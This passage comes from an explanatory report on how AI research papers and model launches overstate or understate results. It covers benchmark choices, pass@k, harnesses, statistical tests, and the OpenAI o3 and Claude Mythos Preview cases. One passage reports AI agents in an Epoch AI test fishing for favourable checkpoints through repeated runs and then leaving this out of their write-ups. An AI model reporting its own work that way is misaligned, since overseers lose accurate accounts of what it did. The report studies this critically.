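The same formula can score a real abstract. Suppose the judge compares an abstract with three personas that score −2, 0 and 2, and rates it bolder than the first two but not the third. The best estimate of its score is the one at which its chances of winning each comparison add up to two, the number it won. That score is about 1.1, where the chances are 96%, 75% and 29%. If the abstract had won all three comparisons, there would be no best finite score, since a higher one would always fit better. Qiu and colleagues therefore assume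 in advance that scores follow a bell curve, which keeps the estimates finite.

They applied this method to 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, comparing each real abstract with all 30 personas. The rankings hardly depended on the choice of personas. When they split the 30 at random into two groups of 15 and scored the papers with each group separately, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.89. People with computer science degrees also compared 69 pairs of abstracts, and their majority choice matched the judge's in 88% of cases.

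Average boldness fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Applied fields such as computer vision scored higher than theoretical ones. An abstract's boldness had almost no correlation with the paper's review scores (−0.015), but bolder papers got more attention. Among papers with similar review scores from the same year and subfield, those scoring one point higher for boldness had about 25 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. For comparison, papers with an average review score one point higher had about 89 more citations. Boldness may not be the cause of the extra attention. Well-known laboratories, for example, might write more boldly and also attract more citations however they write.

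### Bold claims and overstated claims

An abstract overstates when its claims go beyond the results, whether its wording is bold or cautious. A paper whose method halves the cost of training in every test can say so without hedging, while "suggest a modest improvement" is an overstatement if the difference is noise. Qiu's prompt asks the judge which abstract is "more overclaiming", but the judge sees only the two abstracts and not the results, so it can answer only from the wording. Giving every persona the same results keeps the judge from mistaking strong findings for a bold style, but it doesn't establish whether the findings justify the style.

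Papers with bolder abstracts did not get lower review scores, which fits this distinction. If bold abstracts were usually overstated, one might expect reviewers, who read the whole paper, to mark them down. The scores could also mean that reviewers pay little attention to the abstract. Neither team has scored the same papers with both methods, which would show how often bold writing and weak support go together.

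The weakness of direct ratings also applies to RIGOURATE, whose models give each claim a number. James and colleagues reduce the problem by showing the models the relevant evidence and averaging the scores from eight models, and the human check suggests that this partly works. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) also used direct ratings, with a single model scoring how strongly authors state their main result in different sections. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. None were machine-learning journals, but the pattern resembles the one in medicine, where abstracts had more spin than the main text.

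Researchers can check one common kind of claim without AI judges. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined what it takes to call a model "state of the art", meaning the best so far. The phrase often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major conferences, though some of these must refer to other people's models. Authors usually base the claim on an average score across several tasks. Oh argues that readers also expect a meaningful lead, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that doesn't depend on just a few tasks.

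Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on one task and 1 point on another, and loses the other three by 1, 2 and 3 points. A leads by 3 points on average, but it wins only two of the five tasks, and B leads without the first task. A would fail two of Oh's three tests, which require the leader to win more than 60% of tasks and to stay ahead when up to a fifth of them are removed. It would pass the third, which checks whether the lead is large relative to how much it varies between tasks.

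Oh applied these tests to the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between two models, the one with the better average failed at least one test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, failures were most common among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim the lead. Average scores are therefore often a weak basis for claims of superiority. Oh did not check what developers had written about their models, so these results don't measure how many published claims are overstated.

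### AI-written text as a cause

Boldness began to rise at about the time researchers started using chatbots to write. Qiu and colleagues conclude that chatbots largely explain the increase. They divided the 2,000 submissions from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by boldness and used statistical patterns in word choice to estimate how much of the text AI had written. The estimate was 9% in the most cautious group and 21% in the boldest. In the older papers, the estimate stayed below 1% at every level of boldness, so the method does not simply misclassify bold writing as AI writing.

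That is good evidence of a link, but "largely" is harder to justify. Authors who like bold prose may also be keener on AI tools. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that AI accounts for only part of the rise. The average score rose by 0.41, from about −0.97 in 2017–2023 to −0.56 in 2024–2025. The detector attributes about 15% of the recent text to AI. It recognised only 57% of the text in the persona abstracts, although AI wrote all of it, so the true share may be nearer 27%. The personas scored about one point higher than the older human abstracts. If authors' AI-written text is bolder by the same amount, it explains 0.15 to 0.27 points of the increase, or roughly one to two thirds. However, authors may use chatbots quite differently from the personas.

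Separate evidence suggests that chatbots broaden other people's conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular participants into one about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One trial had found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

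The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contain at least one broad conclusion. The second prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
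| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking chatbots for accuracy usually made their summaries more likely to draw a broad conclusion. Across all the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, it nearly doubled the odds. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in those specialists wrote for a medical journal's digest.

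Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this reasoning treats a nonsignificant difference as equivalence, which is one of the spin categories adapted from medicine. Its summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). The recommendation is better supported for the older Claude 2, whose summaries had 19 broad conclusions compared with 20 in the originals.

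The study is an imperfect measure of overstatement because it counts a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as a broader claim, which many readers would not consider an exaggeration, and does not assess whether the original evidence justified the broader wording. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and some newer ones instead understate claims when people use them to revise papers.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked them to revise each one to hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, stating that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. No other model retracted more than 1%. GPT-6 Astra also added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported.

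Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that tried to meet reviewers' objections, while human readers in a small study found those revisions harder to follow. If conferences come to rely on AI reviewers, authors may therefore have a reason to add hedges that don't help readers.

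How much the models hedged depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked them only to polish a paragraph, none added unsupported qualifications. When asked for a scientifically accurate version, GPT-6 Astra hedged about 80% as much as when the request mentioned peer review. In the earlier study, asking for accuracy had made most models' claims broader. The tasks differ, since the earlier study had models summarise results and this one had them revise text, but the results give reason to doubt that AI writing always makes claims stronger.

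AI agents have overstated results in a more familiar way when reporting on their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. The benchmark was a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's improvement after the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

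Both agents nevertheless reported gains. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Because of random variation, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Both agents recognised this in their working notes, where Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own.

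Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. This closely matches the definition of spin. It is a problem for any developer that uses AI agents to run tests and draft capability reports, because someone has to check the working notes as well as the text. But the evidence comes from one task and a handful of models, and Epoch had no comparison group of human researchers who had failed at the same task and written up the result.

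### What the samples leave out

These studies cover conference papers, journal articles, leaderboards and AI-written text, but not launch posts, system cards or risk reports. Many conference papers also claim that a new method beats older ones, which is a different kind of claim from those in system cards. Academic papers that test existing AI models are closer to system cards. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited such papers and found that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

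No comparable measurement of system cards appears to exist. The nearest work is a proposal, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which sorts published safety claims into types and lists the evidence a reader would need to evaluate each type. The types include claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the proposal does not count how many such claims go beyond their evidence.

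Existing tools would not transfer easily to system cards, which have no public peer reviews for a scoring model to use. Developers also withhold some of the evidence, especially on weapons. Both scoring methods look for claims that sound too strong. Qiu and colleagues define a weaker style partly by its narrow scope and its emphasis on limitations, so "our model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons" might score as modest because it describes a limitation of the model. But it is a strong claim that requires a large trial to support it. A tool for system cards would have to score how much evidence a claim needs, regardless of whether the claim makes the model look powerful or weak. Until someone builds one, people can code system cards by hand, since there are far fewer of them than academic papers.

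## How a test result becomes a headline claim

Anyone coding a claim by hand has to retrace the choices the developer made between running a test and writing the summary. The developer chose all or part of a benchmark, the number of attempts, a rival model, the settings for both models and a name for the result. Each choice may be reasonable by itself, but a developer that already knows the scores can make them all in its own favour.

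OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved most of these choices. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It reported scores of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (a hacking test).

### Which benchmark, and how much of it

Whether GPT-6 Astra was the most intelligent model depended on which tests one averaged. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, put Astra first with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis' own index, Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous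 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points less than Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Neither index is wrong, but a lead on one of them is not enough to call a model the "most intelligent".

Missing benchmarks are harder to judge. Chan noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o post covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported when it launched Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. Without those scores, a reviewer using the categories adapted from medicine would classify the omission as a facilitator of spin rather than as spin itself.

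A developer can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. When OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and o4-mini, it tested them on 477 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and excluded 23 that would not run on its systems. For example, a model that solved 334 of the 477 tasks would score 70%. On all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them. OpenAI disclosed the exclusion and gave a technical reason for it, but a two-point lead over a rival tested on the full set could come entirely from leaving out those tasks.

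### How many attempts

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its tasks, so the overall pass@1 is not enough to calculate it. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Its score is 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

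Testers don't know p, so they run the model n times on a task, count the c successes, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that include a success. In one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI runs a model 16 times and reports pass@12, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If one run in 16 succeeds, pass@1 is 6% and pass@12 is 75%, because a random dozen of the 16 runs has a 12 in 16 chance of including the success. If two runs succeed, pass@12 is 95%, although the model failed 14 times.

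Pass@12 is a sensible measure for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, but a poor one for legal advice, where a customer can't tell which of twelve answers is right. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's review use pass@1, pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16, and readers can compare scores only when the number of attempts is the same. In tests for dangerous capabilities, allowing too few attempts understates the model's abilities and makes it look safer than it is.

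Consensus@k scores the model's most common answer from k attempts. On a 2025 mathematics competition, o4-mini scored 99.5% on pass@1 and 100% on consensus@8 when it could run code. OpenAI reported both figures and warned readers not to compare them with the scores of models that couldn't run code.

### Which rival, with which settings

How a model ranks can depend on which version of a rival it is compared with. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published in March 2023. By then OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, and Chan found that it beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. The comparison was therefore unfair, but its conclusion may have been right, since Chan still thought Opus slightly better in everyday use.

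Test settings can matter more than the choice of rival. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's tools and the information kept between steps. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

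| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

OpenAI's headline figure was the highest number in the table. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists had given 98.6%, which matches the Adapter score at maximum effort. Switching to the higher-scoring effort level added 1.3 points, while switching from the standard harness to the Adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and more at the other levels shown.

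The figure then spread in a misleading comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that many outlets, including Constantin's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested with the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous improvement. The 99.9% is also a real result, and may be the better guide for customers whose software preserves the model's reasoning in the same way. But readers cannot tell from the two headline numbers how much of the gain came from the new model.

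A rival's score can also change after publication, which changes the reported gap between the models. Fortune saved copies of the launch post and found that Fable 5.1's score on one test was 87.8% shortly after publication, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day.

### Whether the lead could be chance

Suppose model A answers 62% of 100 questions correctly, model B answers 59% of another 100, and the launch post says that A "outperforms" B. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points (for A, √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100)), so the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 7 points. A's three-point lead has a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +17, which includes zero, so the test does not support "outperforms". Each model would have to answer roughly 2,000 questions for the interval around a three-point lead to exclude zero.

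This calculation assumes that the models answered different questions. Developers usually give both models the same ones, so a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Only the questions on which the models disagree then help to separate them. If A alone is right on b questions, B alone is right on c, and there are n in total,

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

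Suppose A alone is right on eight of the 100 questions and B alone on five. The standard error falls to 3.6 points and the interval narrows to between −4 and +10, which still includes zero. No pattern of answers would make a three-point lead on 100 questions strong enough to support the claim. In the most favourable pattern, A gets everything B gets and three more, but if the models were equally good, all three disagreements would still go to the same model a quarter of the time.

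On a larger test, accounting for the fact that both models answered the same questions can change the conclusion. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the first method gives an interval from −1.3 to +7.3 points, which includes zero. If A alone is right on 80 questions and B alone on 50, the second method gives 0.8 to 5.2 points, and "A outperforms B on this benchmark" is a fair statement. Outsiders can use the second method only if the developer publishes the results for each question.

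Showing a score's uncertainty takes very little space. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of "19% (±6%)" on 48 problems, where ±6% is the standard error.

Even a lead that is not due to chance may be too narrow to justify the phrase "state of the art". In about 52% of Oh's 1,702 comparisons on ten leaderboards, the leader failed at least one of the three tests, which covered the size of the lead, wins across tasks and stability. The failure rate ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard, and it was below half on both language-model leaderboards.

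Part of that total comes from counting a comparison as failed if it fails any one test. On MMLU, 23% to 35% of comparisons failed each individual test. Oh also compared every pair among the top 20 models, whereas a developer claiming the state of the art needs to beat only the previous best. But the leaders can be very close, as on MMLU, where the top two models were less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. Using more of the benchmark's 57 subjects didn't make the rankings more reliable. Oh suggests writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and adding how many tasks the model won.

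### OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while most rivals scored around 2%. The company released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own result for the released model, a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI explained that both the settings and the model had changed. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that in December OpenAI's Mark Chen attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model use far more computation while it works on an answer. In April, his colleague Wenda Zhou explained that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Gülen adds that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score,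 close to what Epoch AI later found.

Results on another benchmark fit this account. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The December version had scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the models were different and that users of the released one could not get the December level of computing. It also disclosed that the December version had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the amount of computing may not account for the whole difference.

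Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test and could only suggest reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. An earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI's test used 290. This difference probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the earlier version means about 45 solved problems, which is already 16% of 290. Unless Epoch AI had replaced many of the old problems, the released model must have failed some that the December model solved.

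Epoch AI's result depended on its test settings too. In November 2025 it let models process ten times as much text on each problem, because newer models kept reaching the limit. Independent testing removes the developer's conflict of interest, but the tester still has to choose that limit.

The 25% score came from a model and a computing budget that customers never received, but it became associated with the name of a product that scored much lower. None of this shows that the score was false. Critics who concluded that OpenAI had invented or inflated it also went beyond the evidence, because Epoch AI had tested a different model.

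OpenAI's stake in the benchmark was another reason for caution. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Access to the answers doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders can't rule it out from a score alone. A result on the 50 questions whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have would be better evidence.

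Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update to FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so neither the 25% nor the 10% is comparable with a current score. The benchmark now has 338 problems, and the 43 hardest make up Tier 4. OpenAI's 98% for Astra corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Later in September, Astra solved the last one still unsolved by any AI model, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

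A test on which the best models score nearly 100% can no longer separate them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model has to work without human help, stay within a budget of $300 per problem, and produce a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models tested solved none.

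### From a score to an ability

Even when everyone accepts a score, someone still has to interpret what it shows about the model's abilities. Stanford HAI's three questions (what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do they match?) apply at this step. The guide's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. The guide considers three claims that someone might base on a high GPQA score.

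| Claim | Does GPQA support it? | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly | Guidance that stops readers from assuming general expertise |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
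| The model can reason at graduate level in general | Largely not | Other kinds of reasoning, agreement with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

The guide judges these claims by five kinds of validity. A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity if its scores agree with an established standard. It has construct validity if it measures the intended ability and not, for example, skill at taking exams. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, and consequential validity concerns the effects of using the score to make decisions. The guide describes its ratings of GPQA as subjective, and another careful reader might rate the second claim more favorably.

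Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 80% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which experts scored 65%, and says the model "reasons better than PhD scientists". The scores alone don't support that claim about reasoning. Someone with a PhD who passes a physics exam can usually also design an experiment and notice when a question makes no sense, because people tend to learn these skills together. A model may have learned to answer exam questions without learning the other skills. For the same reason, one failed test doesn't show that AI cannot reason at all.

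If developers followed this advice strictly, they could hardly make a general claim about any model, but they can support one with results from outside the benchmark. In its launch post, OpenAI mentions alongside Astra's FrontierMath score that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve is good evidence that the ability extends beyond exam-style questions.

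Such successes don't show how often the model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Announcements of proofs also seldom include the number of attempts, the cost or the extent of human guidance. Announced proofs show success on important problems, but a broad claim about mathematical ability also needs a success rate. Fixed benchmarks provide one, though on problems that may not matter.

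### The claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so they could use it to secure their software. The company wrote that AI models had become strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the new model showed "a leap in these cyber skills". Its programme for these organisations, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use of its models.

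Sceptics had reason to doubt the claim. The AI critic Gary Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a cybersecurity specialist who objected that outsiders could not test it, and that Anthropic had not made clear how much humans had helped or under what conditions the model had found the flaws. Other critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

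Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and began by splitting the claim into discovery and exploitation. Discovery means finding a weakness, such as a place where a program can write outside its own memory. Exploitation means turning a known weakness into a working attack, for instance by finding the exact input that makes the program run an attacker's code. A real attack needs both, but a model can improve at one without improving much at the other.

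For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the gap between the two models is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Some of the scores also came from the developers' own tests.

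Other results also suggest a large improvement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview produced 181 fully working exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with two for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. A difference that large is hard to explain by chance. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real, and "leap" seems a fair word, though Anthropic never said how large an improvement would count as one. The lead did not last long. By September, OpenAI was reporting 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that had set Mythos Preview apart.

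The sceptics who considered Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 had mostly been looking at an early version from partway through development, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so a real difference could hardly show.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, probably added to the confusion. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and became the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. Epoch AI reports that the April version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the institute had probably tested the early version, but its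 post called the model simply "Mythos Preview". As with o3, two versions shared a name, but this time the early version's results made the released one look weaker than it was, not stronger.

The absence of a catastrophe was also poor evidence. Wiblin suggests several other explanations for it, including effective safeguards, break-ins nobody has noticed yet and criminals being slow to adopt new tools.

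The sceptics had a stronger case about discovery. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a better model, but Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI knew of no suitable benchmark for settling the question. Settling it would require a test in which Mythos Preview and an older model search the same code on the same budget.

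The more direct comparisons also have problems. The security company AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and the flaws they found had been removed, so even a much better model would have had fewer left to find.

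Figures for Firefox suggest that Mythos Preview made some difference. By Wiblin's rough count, Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, after they began searching with Opus 4.6. In April they fixed 423, including 271 found with Mythos Preview. But Wiblin's figures do not show how much more the developers searched that month.

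Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that it improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Anthropic's sentence used the word "leap" for both discovery and exploitation, so the strong evidence for exploitation made the claim about discovery look better supported than it was. A coder would mark the discovery claim as an overstatement of the evidence available at the time, though later tests could prove it true.

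Some of the most exaggerated claims came from people describing the results secondhand. Wiblin said in a video that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line because a model that finds serious flaws in a system cannot necessarily combine them into a successful break-in. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos on simulated networks that had no active defenders and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

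## Reports that understate what AI can do

The sceptics who saw nothing new in Claude Mythos Preview had mostly judged it by results from a weaker version. Similarly, academic researchers often test an old or cheap model and then draw conclusions about AI in general. If the model did badly, their paper can understate what AI can do, though readers may take it for healthy caution.

### Underclaiming

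In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) named this problem "underclaiming", which means implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman accepted that hype was a serious problem in language research, but thought that researchers trying to correct it often went too far.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment that fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding misleading text to the passages. The best system scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, so errors on the altered version had fallen by about half. Papers published in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems".

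New research also often studies old models. Bowman sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that the same code could generally run, scored 96%.

Some tests make models look weak because researchers build them from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero however good it is, and similar models also do badly. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but they can learn almost nothing about overall ability from the score.

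Bowman gives two safety reasons not to understate what AI can do. A company that sees its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for powerful systems if they misjudge how capable current ones are.

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. He proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers try to carry successes over to the next generation of models and to get rid of failures. The argument rests on chosen examples, which don't show how common underclaiming is.

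### How far behind the tested models are

David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured one part of the problem in *Frontier Lag*, an audit whose main analyses they registered in advance. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Full texts were available for 4,766 of these.

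They measured distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combination of benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150, fix the scale. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the tested model

A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ECI 142.0) when the best available model scored 149.9 would have a gap of 7.9 points. When a paper tested several models, the auditors used the one with the highest ECI, which usually favours the paper.

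The median gap was 10.45 points, across 12,668 papers, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median paper tested a model roughly ten months behind. (The audit's abstract gives higher figures, 10.85 and 5.53, apparently left over from an earlier analysis.)

The gap depends on when the authors ran the test, which only 18.4% of the full texts state. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that state a date and use a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

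| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap, ECI points |
|---|---|
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place 180 days earlier (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| Main analysis, without papers that mention "ChatGPT" but no version | 7.49 |
| Main analysis, taking such mentions as the best model ChatGPT then offered | 2.21 |

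The difference between 10.45 and 3.52 could mean that many authors ran their tests more than 180 days before publication. The best model available at the time would have been weaker, so the 180-day assumption would make these authors look further behind than they were. Assuming a full year instead gives 3.83, close to the 3.52 for the dated papers. But authors who record their test dates may also be more careful in general and choose newer models, in which case 3.52 is too low for everyone else. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 dated papers and measuring how far the gap moves could separate these explanations. Without that check, the audit gives good evidence that the typical paper tests a model behind the best, but not that it is ten months behind.

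Someone reading a paper on the day it appears wants to know how the tested model compares with what is available that day. The first row of the table comes close to giving this comparison, and it shows the largest gap.

How papers that say only "ChatGPT" are counted matters about as much as the dates. When authors gave no version, Gringras and Salahshoor counted the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text of 189 papers named the actual model, and the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Correcting those papers left the overall median at 10.45, but most papers of this kind could not be checked. The opposite assumption, that authors used the best model ChatGPT offered, is probably too generous. In 46 of 75 papers whose tests came after GPT-4o's release, the authors had used an older model.

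### From one model to "AI"

A paper that tests an old model doesn't mislead readers if it names the model and limits its conclusion to that model. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also counted class-level claims, which are conclusions about "AI" or "language models" in general drawn from tests of particular models. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make such a claim (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) and that the odds of making one rise by 23% with each year of publication.

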